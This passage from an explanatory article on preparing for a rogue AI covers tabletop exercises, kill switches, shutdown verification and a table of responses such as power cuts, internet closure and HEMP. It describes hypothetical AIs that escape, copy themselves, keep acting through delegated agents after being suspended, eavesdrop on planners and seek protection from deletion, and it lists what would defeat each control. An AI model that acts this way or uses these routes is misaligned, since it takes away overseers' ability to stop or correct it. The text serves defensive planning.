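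People may also mistake technical failures for an AI attack. In November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, although he said he was 98% certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. If a government shut down the internet every time several large systems failed in the same month, the shutdowns would soon do more damage than most attacks.

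### Deciding what to switch off

Players in every run wanted to switch off the machines that the agents had infected or might infect next. They didn't want to switch off everything, because people depended on many of the same systems. But they didn't know which machines were most dangerous, which infrastructure was most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had nothing better, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

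Private companies own most of these machines and would have to help. Some of the robots are made abroad, so the government might also need help from foreign companies. Some players wanted a physical shutdown switch in each machine, since an AI that controlled the software could ignore an order sent over a network. In two of the runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

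Officials would also need to check that a shutdown had worked. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military supply system in which an operator suspends an AI's authority and sees an on-screen confirmation. But a second AI agent, to which the first had delegated part of the job, keeps issuing orders through a separate service. The operator would find out only from records that neither AI could change.

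Players also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians should help, perhaps even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. The two groups that discussed it agreed only that the government would need a plan for what to tell people.

Players wanted a private channel to China, ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos, and backups for systems such as food, finance and health care. One group pointed out that the AI had probably got into the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise these measures. The players thought the United States had neither a plan for such a crisis nor the means to carry one out.

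### What a two-hour exercise can show

An exercise like this can identify questions that officials would need to answer quickly. Four different groups all got stuck on who attacked, so governments should probably work on attribution before a real attack. The exercise can also reveal disagreements, such as the one over civilians, that might otherwise appear only during a crisis.

The exercise can't show who would win. Nobody played the AI as an opponent that responded to the players' decisions, and every group faced the same second turn whatever it had decided in the first. The researchers assumed in the scenario that the AI had already spread around the world, so the players' pessimism about stopping it isn't evidence that a real AI could get that far. Nobody tested whether the measures the players asked for would work.

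The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so real officials might take much longer to consider that an AI was acting alone. But real officials would also have large staffs and more than two hours. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give a better idea of which preparations change people's decisions.

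### Secrecy and shared switches

Some proposals depend more on how people organise themselves than on new technology. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines an AI of roughly human ability that has escaped from its developer and begun to copy itself across the internet. The essay suggests that humans would need to keep secrets from it. If the AI could listen through phones and cameras, it would know their plans and could focus on working out its next moves.

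The essay compares this to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the enemy's pawns. Two equally good players would no longer have equal chances. Leaders could restore some balance by meeting in secure rooms without connected devices, because the AI would then have to prepare for several possible plans. But a plan that only a few people know is hard to carry out across thousands of sites.

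The essay also proposes giving kill switches to several people, including company directors and political leaders. Any of them could threaten to shut down an AI company that took too many risks, so the switches would be useful before a crisis. The United States and China could hold switches for each other's leading AI companies, and an international agency could check that the switches worked.

More switches would also mean more wrongful shutdowns. If 20 people each had a 1% chance per year of shutting down a safe system because of an error, a grudge or a trick, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Requiring two people to agree would reduce that risk, but then no one could act alone on a warning that the others ignored. None of these switches would reach an AI once it had spread beyond the company's computers.

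People could also try to negotiate, which Vermeer excluded from his study. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to understand the AI's motives so they could communicate with it. An AI that wanted something limited, such as protection from deletion, might accept a deal. But the AI would have to reply, and the two sides would face the trust problems that make Goldstein pessimistic. If its copies no longer acted together, a deal with some of them might not bind the rest.

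### Riding out a crisis

Cold War planners worried that a country might launch its nuclear missiles on a false warning because it feared losing them in a surprise attack. Missiles on submarines made this less likely, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack could wait to find out whether the warning was true.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War developments like this. They worry that countries will race to build AGI because each believes that the first to succeed will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster during the race and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to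 win the race or slow it down.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of the threats of attack proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both proposals mainly concern rivalry between countries, but they could help in a war against machines. A government that expected to survive the first attack would have more time to work out who was responsible, and less reason to hand its weapons to an AI it didn't trust.

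Resilience could also help the enemy, since better-protected data centres would be harder to shut down if an AI took them over. Manual controls for a waterworks help people without helping the AI, so a government preparing for both kinds of war would do best to start with such controls.

### What would have to exist beforehand

None of the options would be ready if a crisis began in 2026, and most of what they lack is ordinary.

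| Response | What people would need in advance | What could still defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting power to data centres | A list of sites, legal authority and staff who can get inside | Copies running elsewhere |
| Closing the internet | Agreements with network operators in many countries, and radios or other links that work without the internet | Satellites, private cables and copies already in place |
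| Hunter/killer AI | A tested program, stored offline, and data centres reserved for it | A more capable enemy, or loss of control over the hunter |
| HEMP | Understandings with other nuclear powers, and supplies for a population without electricity | Shielded equipment and nuclear retaliation |

Every response in the table also depends on detecting the AI early and identifying it correctly. Cutting power is the easiest to prepare for and does the least harm if the alarm is false, but it works only while the AI is in a few places. The later people act, the more they must rely on the responses lower in the table.

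Agreements are especially hard to make during an attack. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone because an attack would leave no time to bring in other countries from scratch. If governments had already agreed what to do, each could shut down infected sites on its own territory, which would be less destructive than any of his three options and more likely to work. They would also need to practise together so that officials would believe a warning call from another country.

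AI companies have also begun to rehearse for a disaster, but their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow. According to Curi, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable.
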